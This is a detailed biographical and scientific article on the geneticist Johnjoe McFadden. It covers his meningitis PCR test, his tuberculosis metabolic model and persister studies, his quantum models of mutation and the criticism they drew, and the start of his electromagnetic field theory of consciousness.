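# Johnjoe McFadden: bacterial geneticist, author and theorist of consciousness

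## Career and research on disease-causing bacteria

Johnjoe McFadden (born 17 May 1956) is a molecular geneticist at the University of Surrey in England who has spent most of his career studying the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and meningitis. He calls this research his paid work. Readers outside microbiology are more likely to know him for quantum biology, the study of whether living cells use quantum effects such as tunnelling and coherence, or for the cemi field theory, his proposal that consciousness is information held in the brain's electromagnetic field. He has also written a popular book on Occam's razor, the principle that explanations should assume no more than they need.

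According to the *About* page on his website, McFadden comes from Donegal, in the north-west of Ireland, and was about five when his family moved to Coventry. He took a degree in biochemistry at Bedford College, London. The University of Surrey's staff page, *Professor Johnjoe McFadden*, dates the degree to 1978, while other biographical accounts give 1977. He earned a PhD at Imperial College in 1982 under Ken Buck, on the genetics of viruses that infect fungi. He then spent two years at St Mary's Hospital Medical School on a human genetics project that, by his own account, went badly, and four years at St George's Hospital Medical School with the surgeon John Hermon-Taylor, studying Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. Surrey appointed him lecturer in 1988, reader in 1994 and professor in 2001. The December 2025 version of the staff page lists him as Professor of Molecular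 Genetics and Associate Dean (International).

Nearly all of this work, and some of his more speculative writing, depends on a few facts about DNA. The molecule consists of two strands wound round each other. Each strand carries a sequence of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, A, T, G and C. A on one strand pairs with T on the other, and G pairs with C, with hydrogen bonds holding each pair together. Because the sequence of either strand determines the other, a cell can copy its DNA by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. A gene is a stretch of DNA whose sequence specifies a product, usually a protein. A mutation is a change in the sequence, such as the replacement of one base by another, and a bacterium passes it on to its descendants.

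At St George's, McFadden began studying mycobacteria, the group that includes the tuberculosis bacillus. He investigated the suspicion that one of them, which causes a gut disease in cattle called paratuberculosis, also plays a part in Crohn's disease. In 1987 he, Hermon-Taylor and three colleagues published a method of examining related mycobacteria by the pattern of fragments produced when enzymes cut their DNA. Some researchers still suspect a link with Crohn's disease, but it is not generally accepted, because finding the bacterium in an inflamed gut does not show that it caused the inflammation.

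### A DNA test for meningitis

The meningococcus, *Neisseria meningitidis*, lives harmlessly in many people's throats but occasionally invades the blood or the membranes around the brain. Untreated, it can kill half of those it invades, according to *Current methods in the diagnosis of invasive meningococcal disease* (Ciftci, Ocal and colleagues, 2025). Doctors therefore give antibiotics when they suspect the disease, but this makes it harder to confirm by culture, the traditional test, which requires growing live bacteria from a sample. After injected antibiotics, the share of blood cultures that yield meningococci drops from 50% to below 5%, a figure cited in *Polymerase chain reaction for diagnosis of meningococcal meningitis* (Ni, Knight and colleagues, 1992). In this *Lancet* paper, McFadden and four co-authors offered an alternative to culture.

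The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) looks for DNA, which outlasts the cell it came from. It works in cycles:

1. Heat separates the two strands of any DNA in the sample.
2. As the mixture cools, primers (short synthetic strands) pair with the sequences at either end of the chosen target.
3. An enzyme, DNA polymerase, extends each primer base by base along the strand it has found, and so completes a new copy of the target.

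Under ideal conditions, each cycle doubles the number of copies, so one molecule becomes 2ⁿ after *n* cycles, or about a billion after thirty. If the target is absent, the primers have nothing to pair with and these copies do not accumulate. The method's specificity therefore depends on how specific the target is.

Ni and colleagues chose IS1106, a 1,137-base insertion sequence, which is a piece of DNA that can move about within a genome. The meningococcus carries several copies, so the reaction has several starting points in each cell. They ran the test blind on 54 samples of spinal fluid, some from patients with meningococcal disease and some from controls. Sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) and specificity (the share of unaffected people correctly cleared) were both 91%. The aim was a test that would still work after patients had been given antibiotics, and earlier antibiotics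 did not lower its sensitivity.

Those two percentages correspond to about five wrong results in all, so neither is precise. The specificity also matters more when fewer of the people tested have the disease. If half of them have it, a positive result is right 91% of the time. If only one in ten has it, a positive result is right barely more than half the time, because false positives from the healthy majority almost equal the true positives. A small bedside trial can hide this problem, but testing at a national laboratory would expose it.

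In 1996 the group moved to blood, which is far easier to take than spinal fluid. Newcombe and colleagues explained in *PCR of peripheral blood for diagnosis of meningococcal disease* (1996) that clinical diagnoses had become harder to confirm in the preceding few years. Between late 1995 and early 1997, the national Meningococcal Reference Unit tried out a version of the IS1106 test that showed the PCR product by a colour change on a plate, using specimens from more than 5,000 patients. *False positive diagnosis of meningococcal infection by the IS1106 PCR ELISA* (1998) reported that the assay was highly sensitive, but a number of its positives came from organisms other than the meningococcus, and the unit withdrew it as a front-line screen.

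The failure occurred because insertion sequences can move between species and even between genera, so a sequence that looks unique to one bacterium may turn up in another. The fault lay in the target, not the plate, so it also affects the 1992 test and any blood test built on the same sequence, but not PCR in general. A Manchester laboratory was already using a different target. *Non-culture diagnosis and serogroup determination of meningococcal B and C infection* (Borrow, Claus and colleagues, 1997) describes the laboratory's assay, which detected *siaD*, a gene for the enzyme sialyltransferase. The assay could distinguish group B from group C meningococci, which helps doctors decide whether to vaccinate a patient's contacts.

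DNA testing spread quickly. *PCR and the investigation of meningococcal infection* reports that doctors in Birmingham had PCR done in 123 of 273 suspected or confirmed cases over three years from April 1996. In 33 cases, it gave the only positive laboratory result. British practice now relies on real-time PCR, which measures the copied DNA as it accumulates. GPnotebook's *Polymerase chain reaction (PCR) tests for bacterial meningitis and meningococcal disease*, a reference page for clinicians, advises testing whole blood as soon as possible, because early samples are more likely to be positive. Laboratories still use culture alongside PCR, and Ciftci and colleagues add whole-genome sequencing for tracing strains and outbreaks, where a laboratory can afford it.

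The record shows that McFadden helped to develop an early PCR test for one form of meningitis, and that it still worked after antibiotics in a small blinded trial. His publishers go too far in crediting him with inventing the first successful molecular test for meningitis. The abstract of the 1992 paper describes the test as fast and sensitive but doesn't claim it was the first, and the work had five authors. "Successful" also needs qualifying, given what happened when the reference unit put the same target to routine use.

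### A working model of the tuberculosis bacterium

Tuberculosis became the group's larger subject. The disease killed over 1.2 million people in 2024 and made 10.7 million ill, according to the World Health Organization's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* (2025). Surrey's staff page still lists three million deaths a year, a figure well out of date. Treatment takes months and requires a combination of drugs. The bacillus grows slowly and is dangerous to handle, which makes experiments on its metabolism laborious. McFadden and his colleagues tried to do some of these experiments by computer.

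Their model, GSMN-TB, lists the chemical reactions the bacterium can carry out, as far as these are known from its genome and published biochemistry. Beste, Hooper and colleagues (2007) counted 849 reactions, 739 chemical compounds and 726 genes in *GSMN-TB*. They took 57% of the reactions from an existing model of a related soil bacterium, *Streptomyces coelicolor*, and added much of the rest by hand, including the pathways that build the bacillus's unusual waxy coat.

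The mathematics, flux balance analysis, needs no knowledge of how fast each enzyme works. Let **v** be the list of fluxes, the rates at which the reactions run, and let **S** be a table with one row per compound and one column per reaction, whose entries record how many molecules of the compound that reaction makes (positive) or uses (negative). If the cell is in a steady state, no compound inside it piles up or runs out, so

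**S · v = 0**

for every internal compound. Each flux also has a lower and an upper limit, αⱼ ≤ vⱼ ≤ βⱼ. Many sets of fluxes satisfy these conditions, and the computer picks one that makes growth, treated as a reaction that consumes the cell's building materials in fixed proportions, as large as possible.

A toy cell with one nutrient and three reactions shows the procedure. Reaction 1 imports the nutrient at a rate v₁ of at most 10 units an hour. Reaction 2 turns it into new cell material at a rate v₂ of at most 6. Reaction 3 excretes what is left, at a rate v₃. The nutrient's row in **S** is (1, −1, −1), so the balance is v₁ − v₂ − v₃ = 0. Maximum growth is v₂ = 6, which the cell can reach by importing 6 and excreting nothing, or by importing 10 and excreting 4. Because the other rates can vary in this way, Beste and colleagues also computed the full range each flux could take at maximum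 growth. Deleting a gene means setting its reaction's rate to zero. Growth stops without reaction 1, so its gene is essential. The gene for reaction 3 is dispensable because growth stays at 6 without it.

They ran such deletions through the whole model and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which another team had disrupted genes throughout the real bacterium and recorded which mutants failed to grow. The model's headline accuracy was 78%, but because most genes are dispensable, a rule that called every gene dispensable would have scored about 77% at the experimental cut-off used for that figure. At the experimenters' own cut-off, the model scored 76% and the rule only 65%, which is a more persuasive comparison. The model also revealed at least one probable error in the experiment, because it marked as essential the gene *inhA*, the target of the standard drug isoniazid, which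 the mutant screen had listed as dispensable.

The team tested a prediction about slow growth, a state they thought relevant to the bacillus's long survival in the body. When they slowed the simulated cell's doubling time from 23 hours to 69, the flow through the reaction catalysed by an enzyme called isocitrate lyase increased greatly. They then grew real cells at the two speeds and found that the enzyme was twice as active in the slow ones (42.7 against 21.2 units). Researchers had generally linked this enzyme to the bacillus's ability to live on fat from its host, but Beste and colleagues proposed that it had a wider role in slow growth itself.

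The result is good evidence that the model can usefully guide experiments, though its wider role is less certain. The cells were BCG, the vaccine strain of a close relative, and the team believed they were feeding on a fatty acid released by a detergent in the culture medium. Infection poses a harder problem, because the calculation assumes that a bacterium grows as fast as it can, which is probably not true inside a patient. To address this, the team offered a second growth formula that includes the components needed for disease, and treated its predictions as qualitative.

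Surrey's page calls GSMN-TB the first genome-scale model of the tuberculosis bacillus. *A systematic evaluation of Mycobacterium tuberculosis Genome-Scale Metabolic Networks* lists it as joint first with a rival, iNJ661, also published in 2007, and counts 16 related models descended from or including the pair. Other groups also used GSMN-TB. *The Mycobacterium tuberculosis Drugome and Its Polypharmacological Implications*, for example, used it to predict which potential drug targets are essential to the bacterium.

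### Persisters

Infections such as tuberculosis are slow to cure partly because a few bacteria survive a drug that kills their genetically identical neighbours. The American microbiologist Gladys Hobby noticed this with penicillin in 1942, and two years later Joseph Bigger named the survivors persisters. In his cultures of *Staphylococcus*, they were about one cell in a million. A persister's descendants are as vulnerable to the drug as the original population, whereas bacteria that are resistant in the usual sense pass a protective gene to their offspring.

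Measurements averaged over a whole test tube miss such rare cells, so McFadden's group watched bacteria one at a time. In *Loss of phenotypic inheritance associated with ydcI mutation*, Hingley-Wilson, Ma and colleagues (2020) held *E. coli* in a shallow chamber under a microscope and used software to track each cell and its offspring. They grew the cells for two hours, exposed them to the antibiotic ampicillin for six, let them recover for six and then exposed them to ampicillin again. The second dose distinguished persisters, whose progeny died, from resistant mutants.

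The study compared 17 persisters with 1,644 ordinary cells. Persisters had lengthened more slowly before drug exposure, as the group expected from earlier work. They had also been shorter at birth, which was a new finding. The two traits are compatible because *E. coli* adds a roughly constant length before it divides, whatever its starting size, so a cell that lengthens slowly takes longer to divide.

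The group also studied HipQ, a mutant strain that produces unusually many persisters. Its cells grew no more slowly on average than normal ones. What differed was the family resemblance: the correlation between a mother's rate of lengthening and her daughter's was less than half that in the normal strain. Suzanne Hingley-Wilson called it "memory loss" in a University of Surrey press release. The paper offers a mathematical reason why forgetting might matter. Suppose that growth rate drifts at random along a family line but is always pulled back towards the average, and that τ is the time over which a line remembers its rate. For random kicks of strength D, the variance of growth rates in the population is

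**σ² = D / τ**

so halving the memory doubles the variance, and more cells land at the very slow end, where persisters come from.

Sequencing identified two altered genes in HipQ. Deleting one of them, *ydcI*, from another strain raised the number of persisters, while deleting the other did not. This is solid evidence that *ydcI* affects how many persisters form. The evidence linking this effect to memory is weaker. Among cells without *ydcI*, sisters were less alike in division time, but there was no sign of the reduced resemblance between mothers and daughters in growth rate on which the equation depends. The measurements also didn't show the wider spread of growth rates; the researchers suggest that noise hid it.

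A year later, Urbaniec, Xu and colleagues (2021) widened the group's account in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in persisters*, arguing that slow growth is neither sufficient nor necessary for persistence. They proposed a "hunker" theory instead, in which any chance variation that slows the drug's effect can help a cell survive, including slow growth or metabolism, poor uptake, and pumps that expel the drug. Their best example comes from mycobacteria. Isoniazid is harmless to them until a bacterial enzyme, KatG, activates it, and in single-cell experiments survival depended on chance fluctuations in KatG rather than on growth rate.

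Johnson and Levin (2013) had earlier proposed a similar idea, that persistence is simply "stuff happens", the product of many kinds of error in cell replication. In their hypothesis, those errors still led to a pause in replication or a slower metabolism, which the hunker theory does not require. Because the hunker theory admits any mechanism, it is hard to refute and does not predict which mechanism will matter for a given drug.

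Later evidence has favoured the broader view over the 2020 emphasis on slow cells. In *Observation of persister cell histories reveals diverse modes of survival* (2025), Umetani, Fujisawa and colleagues followed more than a million cells of a normal *E. coli* strain. They exposed about 380,000 cells from a growing culture to ampicillin and found six persisters, all of which had been growing and dividing before exposure at the same pace as the cells that died. But among cells from a culture that had stopped growing, most ampicillin persisters had been inactive before exposure. With a second antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, every persister whose history the team could trace had been growing, whichever culture it came from. *A link between aging and persistence* likewise found no spontaneous switch into dormancy during stable growth.

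The two studies included only seventeen and six persisters, and their strains and culture histories differed, so the results don't necessarily contradict each other. But slow growth before treatment can no longer be considered a general feature of persisters, even in *E. coli*. Tuberculosis makes the question urgent, but Hingley-Wilson and colleagues left open whether a loss of resemblance between related cells has anything to do with persistence in that disease.

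## Quantum biology: the mutation hypothesis, Quantum Evolution and Life on the Edge

In 1988, the year McFadden became a lecturer at Surrey, the geneticists John Cairns, Julie Overbaugh and Stephan Miller published "The origin of mutants" in *Nature*. They had taken *E. coli* that could not digest lactose and spread them on plates where lactose was the only food. Over the following days, some of the starved cells acquired mutations that let them use it and grew into colonies. When the team delayed adding the lactose, useful mutants did not build up in the meantime, and mutations seemed to appear only in the gene the bacteria needed to change. Standard evolutionary theory holds that mutations arise regardless of their usefulness and that selection then sorts them, but Cairns and his colleagues suggested that starving bacteria might be able to choose which mutations occur. Geneticists came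 to call the disputed effect adaptive mutation.

McFadden had been reading a popular book on quantum mechanics by John Gribbin, and he wondered whether a starved cell might act as the observer of its own genome. He sketched a mechanism and, knowing his physics was rudimentary, offered Surrey's physicists a seminar. McFadden recalled that they were polite and justifiably sceptical. One of them, the theoretical physicist Jim Al-Khalili, offered afterwards to help. The two met occasionally for several years, mostly to reject ideas, before publishing "A quantum mechanical model of adaptive mutation" in the journal *BioSystems* in 1999. Al-Khalili told Discover that senior colleagues had warned him off the work as "wacky".

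### Tunnelling, coherence and decoherence

In quantum tunnelling, a particle passes through an energy barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. Quantum mechanics describes a proton by a wave, and part of that wave can extend through a thin barrier, so there is a small chance of finding the proton on the far side. This chance falls steeply as the particle's mass or the barrier's width increases, so electrons and protons tunnel far more readily than larger objects.

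The proton is in a superposition of both positions until something registers which side it is on. Each position has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of finding the proton there. While the system is coherent, the amplitudes can interfere, reinforcing or cancelling one another as waves do. Contact with the surroundings destroys coherence, because a colliding molecule or departing photon carries away information about the proton's position. After this loss, called decoherence, the two positions have ordinary probabilities that no longer interfere.

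McFadden and Al-Khalili's model relied on both proton tunnelling and lasting coherence. Evidence of tunnelling in a cell is not evidence of lasting coherence, because a proton can tunnel even in surroundings that destroy coherence almost at once.

### The 1999 model

The hydrogen bonds between paired DNA bases involve protons, whose positions help determine which base pairs with which. If a proton moves to an alternative site, the base becomes a tautomer, a variant that can pair differently. For example, guanine altered in this way can pair with thymine instead of cytosine. Watson and Crick had already suggested that such shifts might cause mutations. In *Proton Tunnelling in DNA Mutation*, McFadden notes that heat can also carry the proton over the energy barrier between the two sites, without tunnelling.

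Suppose that a starved cell copies a stretch of DNA containing such a proton. If the proton has stayed put, the new strand receives a C, and the cell makes a protein with the amino acid arginine at the corresponding place. If the proton has tunnelled, the new strand receives a T and the protein has histidine there instead. McFadden and Al-Khalili let the superposition spread from the proton to everything that depends on it, so that the state of the whole cell was

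**Ψ = α (proton unmoved, C, arginine) + β (proton moved, T, histidine)**

Here |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of the two outcomes, and |β|² is very small. Without lactose, the two versions interact with their surroundings in the same way, so the cell stays coherent for a while. Random heat eventually makes it decohere, almost always into the unmutated version, and the process begins again. With lactose present, the histidine version can feed, grow and divide, which makes that outcome irreversible. Unmutated cells can go through the process again, so mutants accumulate, but only where the mutation is useful. In the model, the gain in mutation rate is proportional to the ratio of the decoherence rates with and without lactose.

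In a 2001 reply to a critic, McFadden and Al-Khalili restated the idea with a box containing two wells, X and Y. A million particles start in X and can tunnel to Y and back, and at any moment about ten are in Y. Repeatedly opening the box to look changes nothing, but if one removes the particles found in Y, others tunnel across to replace them.

Each removal takes about one particle in 100,000, so the fraction left in the box after *n* removals is

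**(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ**

If Y has time to refill between removals, about 1% of the particles are gone after 1,000 removals and about 63% after 100,000. Without removals, Y would still hold ten particles.

The same calculation applies to a classical system. If heat were shaking marbles over a ridge between two hollows, removing those in the shallower hollow would drain the deeper one at the same rate. Chemists routinely push a reversible reaction forward by removing its product. Tunnelling may determine how fast Y refills, but the calculation does not involve interference between amplitudes.

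Ogryzko (2008), in *On two quantum approaches to adaptive mutations in bacteria*, made this objection on biological grounds. Vasily Ogryzko was open to quantum explanations and had published his own for adaptive mutation in 1997. He pointed out that once the copying enzyme has misread the shifted base, the cell contains a mutant strand of DNA. Coherence could vanish at that moment and the cell would still make the new enzyme, digest the lactose and pass on the mutation. He concluded that the model might work, but as a classical process.

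The classical version has a difficulty that the box of particles obscures. A miscopied strand persists unless the cell repairs it, so mutants should accumulate in starved bacteria with or without lactose. The experiments of 1988 seemed to show that they accumulated only when lactose was present. In the quantum version, coherence allowed the whole cell, including the new strand, to return to its unmutated state. The model's distinctive prediction therefore depends on a bacterium remaining coherent long enough for this to happen.

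### Quantum Evolution and its critics

McFadden extended the argument in his first popular book, *Quantum Evolution* (2000), which also contains an early version of his theory of consciousness. Its boldest proposal concerns the origin of life. Natural selection requires something that copies itself, and McFadden argued that chance was very unlikely to have produced the first such molecule in the time available, perhaps 100 million years. For example, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) with 32 units drawn from 20 kinds has 20³², or about 4 × 10⁴¹, possible sequences. McFadden also considered RNA, which many biologists think came first, an implausible product of the early Earth's chemistry.

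He suggested instead that a peptide sealed in a pore of rock or a tiny droplet might have existed in a superposition of many sequences. If one of these sequences could copy itself, the copying would have made it distinguishable from the rest and fixed it as the real outcome. To improve the odds, he invoked the inverse quantum Zeno effect, in which a series of measurements steers a system towards a particular state. According to *McFadden's Quantum Biology* (2006), a summary on a philosophy blog, the book proposes that early replicators repeatedly returned to superposition, gaining complexity each time, and defines life partly by a cell's ability to make quantum measurements on itself.

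The Cambridge physicist Matthew Donald wrote the most thorough response, *Quantum Evolution by Johnjoe McFadden* (2001). He called the first half of the book excellent popular science and admitted that it had shaken his confidence in the standard account of how life began, but he considered the physics deeply flawed.

Donald's main objection was that the 1999 model required a bacterium to stay coherent for 1 to 100 seconds. Arginine has one more nitrogen atom and five more hydrogens than histidine, and the molecules around a protein respond to such differences. He wrote that, as a general rule, coherence disappears at least as easily as the smallest quantities of heat pass between molecules, which happens constantly in a warm fluid. Isolating a cell well enough to prevent this would mean putting it in a vacuum, which would kill it. The problem was worse for the quantum peptide, because replacing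 its smallest amino acid, glycine, with its largest, tryptophan, displaces more than five water molecules, and every molecule in the droplet would soon be affected by the change.

McFadden and Al-Khalili replied that a few of the cell's internal motions might be shielded even if the cell as a whole was not. They argued that coherence is lost when information about where particles are escapes, and that the light cells give off has too long a wavelength to reveal a shift of about an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre). This is a fair point about light, but vibrations also leave the cell, and the two conceded that they had very little data on those. They insisted only that nobody had shown the hypothesis to be wrong.

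The estimate of 1 to 100 seconds came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures how long the magnetic orientation, or spin, of protons takes to settle after a disturbance. McFadden and Al-Khalili put such times into a standard formula for decoherence. Donald called this an error, because a proton's position exchanges energy with its surroundings much more easily than its spin does, and because the model involves far more than one proton. They replied that the right value was completely unknown and that a measured quantity that somewhat resembled it was better than a guess. They agreed that their argument was "indeed weak" on the number of protons. Their only estimate was for the spin of one proton, which can't support a claim about an entire cell.

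Donald's third objection was that measurement ought to slow mutation down. Over short times, the probability that a proton has tunnelled grows with the square of the time, as λ²t², where λ sets the speed of the process. If something checks the proton *N* times in a period *T*, and each check that finds it unmoved resets the clock, the total probability is about

**N × λ²(T/N)² = λ²T²/N**

so ten times as many checks give a tenth as many mutations. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect. The inverse effect exists too, and McFadden's own example was a set of polarising filters. Two filters at right angles block all light, but with a third between them at 45°, a quarter of the light that passes the first gets through the last. If each of nine successive filters is turned 10° further than the one before, about 76% does. Someone has to set those angles, however, and Donald saw no reason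 why molecules on a lifeless planet should have arranged themselves so helpfully.

The reply did not defend the inverse Zeno effect, saying that only a resemblance to it had been claimed and that the proposed mechanism depended on capturing the mutants, as in the box of particles. That answers the charge that observation alone would slow mutation, but it also brings back the version of the argument that works without quantum mechanics. The reply offered no detailed model of the origin of life, and suggested that an improbable series of measurements might still be the most plausible explanation available.

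They also cited several recent experiments to show that coherence can survive in unexpected places. One reported that a carbon-based material, doped C₆₀, became superconducting at 117 kelvin (−156 °C). Bell Labs' successor now lists that paper, *High-temperature superconductivity in lattice-expanded C-60* (2001), as retracted. Its lead author was Jan Hendrik Schön, whose results became one of the best-known frauds in modern physics. In November 2002 the Los Angeles Times' *Published Papers of Discredited Scientist Withdrawn* reported that his co-authors were retracting all of their joint papers in *Science*. McFadden and Al-Khalili could not have known this in 2001. Their other examples, such as protons tunnelling together in a network of hydrogen bonds, did not depend on Schön's work, but none came close to demonstrating a coherent cell.

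Other reviewers were divided over *Quantum Evolution*. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and found the argument persuasive. The evolutionary biologist Wallace Arthur reviewed it unfavourably in *Heredity*. The computer scientist Tony Hey, writing in *Times Higher Education* ("A cat and frogs in tiny taffeta pants", 2001), enjoyed the storytelling but was uneasy about the "quantum peptide chain", whose plausibility he found hard to estimate.

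Meanwhile, geneticists were finding ordinary explanations for the seemingly directed mutations that had prompted the hypothesis. One is that starvation puts a few cells into a hypermutable state, in which they make errors throughout their DNA. Only the cells that happen to gain a useful mutation form colonies, so the mutations look directed. Patricia Foster and other geneticists supported this by finding extra mutations in genes that were not under selection. Another explanation is gene amplification. If the faulty gene still works slightly, a cell that happens to carry several copies can grow slowly on lactose, though the extra copies bring no advantage without it. As the copies multiply, so does the chance that one of them will mutate into a working form.

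Ogryzko noted in 2008 that researchers had challenged both mechanisms, and they still disagree about how much each contributes. But neither mechanism needs new physics. The standard test strain is also a problem for the proton model, because its faulty gene has a frameshift, an error in the number of bases, whereas a misplaced proton would normally substitute one base for another. McFadden writes that adaptive mutation "became messy", that the need for anything exotic became less clear, and that the 1999 paper "did not make many converts". A few researchers still pursue the idea. *Environment assisted quantum model for studying RNA-DNA-error correlation*, for example, builds on Ogryzko's version.

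### Photosynthesis and Life on the Edge

McFadden went back to bacteria and Al-Khalili to particle physics. Then a 2007 paper on photosynthesis from Graham Fleming's laboratory at Berkeley made scientists more receptive to their ideas. Plants and photosynthetic bacteria catch light with clusters of pigment molecules, which pass the energy to a site where it can drive chemical reactions. The energy makes well over a thousand steps on average and almost always arrives, according to Scholes and Fleming (2026), in *What is quantum biology?*. Scientists had usually pictured it hopping at random from one pigment to the next. Fleming's team fired very short laser pulses at a pigment complex from green sulphur bacteria, cooled to 77 kelvin, and recorded oscillations in the response that lasted for hundreds of femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). They interpreted these oscillations as coherence,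 with the energy spread across several pigments at once and moving like a wave.

McFadden found the result jaw-dropping. He recalls that in the early 2000s, claiming that quantum mechanics did anything interesting in biology was close to admitting mental illness, but now the subject had become almost respectable. He and Al-Khalili organised a workshop at Surrey, and then each began his own book. In 2012 they discovered over coffee that both planned to open with migrating birds, and McFadden sent over his draft chapter that evening to show he had not stolen the idea. Al-Khalili rang the next morning to propose a joint book, which became *Life on the Edge* (2014).

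The book's cases vary widely in strength. The strongest is tunnelling in enzymes, the proteins that speed up a cell's reactions. Chemists test for it by replacing hydrogen with deuterium, which behaves almost identically but weighs twice as much and so tunnels less. In some enzymes the reaction runs orders of magnitude faster with ordinary hydrogen, which Scholes and Fleming take as evidence of tunnelling.

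European robins can find their direction from a magnetic field in a windowless room. The leading explanation is that light separates a pair of electrons in a protein called cryptochrome, and that the field's direction affects how readily the pair recombines. Scholes and Fleming consider it unclear whether entanglement, the specifically quantum link between the two electrons, is important to this compass. The book also covers the more contentious theory that the nose detects molecular vibrations by electron tunnelling. It then returns to mutation and the origin of life, where it describes any quantum scenario as still highly speculative.

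The Royal Society shortlisted *Life on the Edge* for its 2015 science book prize, which went to Gaia Vince's *Adventures in the Anthropocene*. The novelist Philip Pullman, who had earlier contributed to a volume that McFadden co-edited, praised the clarity of *Life on the Edge*. The science writer Brian Clegg (2014) found the topic fascinating but parts of the book very tedious.

The photosynthesis evidence has since lost much of its force. In "Quantum biology revisited" (2020), Jianshu Cao and colleagues argued that electronic coherence in these complexes is too brief to affect energy transfer, and that the long-lasting beats came mainly from molecular vibrations set off by the laser pulses. Experiments at a range of temperatures support this. "Quantum coherent energy transport in the Fenna–Matthews–Olson complex at low temperature", a study of the same type of complex that Fleming's team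 had used, reports that electronic coherence could in principle sustain energy transfer at 20 kelvin but is irrelevant at the temperatures of living things.

The argument continues. Lorenzoni, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Full microscopic simulations uncover persistent quantum effects in primary photosynthesis*, simulated the complex without the usual simplifications and found that coherence persisted at room temperature for about as long as the energy takes to move. If they are right, coherence lasts long enough that it could affect how the energy moves, but that would still leave open whether it helps a bacterium harvest light.

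Fleming is now cautious. He and Gregory Scholes write that coherence contributes "in a subtle way" and seems to optimise energy transfer more than it speeds it up, although they regard the matter as unsettled. They acknowledge that every such experiment uses pulses that inevitably create coherence, which makes it very hard to tell what the complex would do in sunlight. They think the field still lacks a simple and compelling example of a biological function that a classical system could not normally perform.

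### Proton tunnelling in DNA

In 2018 the University of Surrey nevertheless opened a doctoral training centre in quantum biology with £1 million from the Leverhulme Trust, and McFadden and Al-Khalili returned to the question of whether protons tunnel in DNA. The 1999 paper was entirely theoretical. So are the best-developed results since then, though they rest on far more detailed calculations.

Louie Slocombe, Marco Sacchi and Al-Khalili modelled the pairing of G with C in "An open quantum systems approach to proton tunnelling in DNA" (2022), allowing for the disruptive effect of the surroundings. They calculated that the rate of proton tunnelling is several orders of magnitude higher than that of heat-driven hopping, and that about 1.73 × 10⁻⁴ of the pairs (one in 5,800) are in the altered form at any moment.

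That figure is surprisingly high, given that *E. coli* ends up with only about one new mutation for every few billion bases it copies. Nearly all the altered pairs would have to revert, or the cell would have to correct the resulting errors. Other calculations give much lower figures. *How proton transfer impacts hachimoji DNA* (2023), a study of a synthetic DNA with eight bases, puts the ratio of altered to normal pairs in ordinary DNA at around 10⁻⁹. The estimates differ by five orders of magnitude, so it is too early to say what share of natural mutations tunnelling causes.

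A second calculation from 2022, *Quantum Tunnelling Effects in the Guanine-Thymine Wobble Misincorporation via Tautomerism*, examines what happens after G has mispaired with T. The mismatched pair is normally misshapen, but a shifted proton gives it the shape of a correct pair. Protons can then cross between the two bases over a barrier of only 0.356 electronvolts, roughly a hundred million times a second. Tunnelling makes this crossing about 18 times faster than it would be classically. Work on the basic mechanism continues, for example in *The Rigid Double Harmonic Oscillator Model of DNA Base Pairs* (2026).

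These results lend some support to half of the 1999 proposal. If they are right, protons tunnel in DNA, and some mutations may begin that way. But the Surrey calculations describe protons that settle into equilibrium very quickly while their surroundings continually disturb them, whereas the 1999 proposal involved a bacterium held in superposition for seconds. The calculations also give no reason to expect useful mutations to occur more often than useless ones. Even the claim that tunnelling causes some mutations still needs an experimental test. The deuterium test that worked for enzymes is an obvious candidate, but growing bacteria in heavy water slows so many other reactions that a change in their mutation rate would be hard to interpret.

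## The electromagnetic field theory of consciousness and its claims about AI

McFadden planned a chapter of *Quantum Evolution* on the theory of consciousness proposed by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff. They attribute moments of awareness to quantum states that collapse inside microtubules, the protein tubes that help a cell keep its shape. McFadden stopped believing the theory and wrote up his own electromagnetic proposal instead. He developed it into the cemi field theory in two papers in 2002.

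The theory uses classical electromagnetic fields, so it does not need the delicate quantum states that caused so much trouble for McFadden's ideas about mutation. Nobody doubts that the brain has such a field. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks it up as small voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects its magnetic part outside the head. Researchers disagree about whether the field has any effect and whether it is conscious.

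### From firing neurons to a conscious field

When someone looks at a face, separate parts of the brain process its colour, outline and movement, yet the person sees one face. The binding problem is the question of how this scattered information becomes one experience. *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (McFadden, 2020) argues that neurons cannot solve it alone, because they combine information only over time. McFadden imagines a computer program that recognises photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. By the time its last logic gate outputs a match, the first gates may be working on the next picture, so no physical thing contains all the information behind the answer at any one moment. He thinks the same is true of a chain of neurons. A field is different because its value at each point depends on all the sources around it at once.

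The theory then goes as follows:

1. A firing neuron moves charged particles across its membrane, which disturbs the surrounding field. McFadden estimates that one neuron's disturbance extends about 80 micrometres and takes in 200 other neurons at most.
2. The disturbances add up. If *N* neurons each contribute a wave of height *a*, the total is *Na* when they fire in step but only about √*N* × *a* when their timing is random. For 10,000 neurons, synchrony makes the field about 100 times stronger.
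3. The combined field unites the information from the synchronised neurons, and this united information is what a person experiences.
4. The field acts back on the brain by slightly changing the voltage across neurons' membranes. Such an influence, without a synapse between the cells, is called ephaptic coupling. It is normally too weak to make a resting neuron fire, but it can tip one that is already close to firing.

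On the last step, McFadden (2023), in *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, argues that the field must at least exceed the random thermal voltage fluctuations across a membrane, which he puts at about 13 microvolts. Electrodes in brain tissue typically record 1 to 1,000 microvolts, so he considers the field strong enough. However, those electrodes measure the voltage between two places in the tissue, and only part of it appears across any one membrane, so the comparison is loose.

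He also uses the field to explain why conscious thought deals with one thing at a time. People can whistle while riding a bicycle but cannot do long division in their heads while chatting. He argues that separate circuits can handle different automatic tasks, but that the brain has only one field, where two thoughts disturb each other like ripples from two stones thrown into a pond. However, ripples pass through each other and continue, and thousands of phone calls share one electromagnetic field, with receivers separating them by frequency. If thoughts compete, the competition must come from the way neurons respond, and in McFadden's own account the strongest signal wins by recruiting more neurons. Global workspace theory, a leading rival in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, already includes competition between neural signals and needs no conscious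 field.

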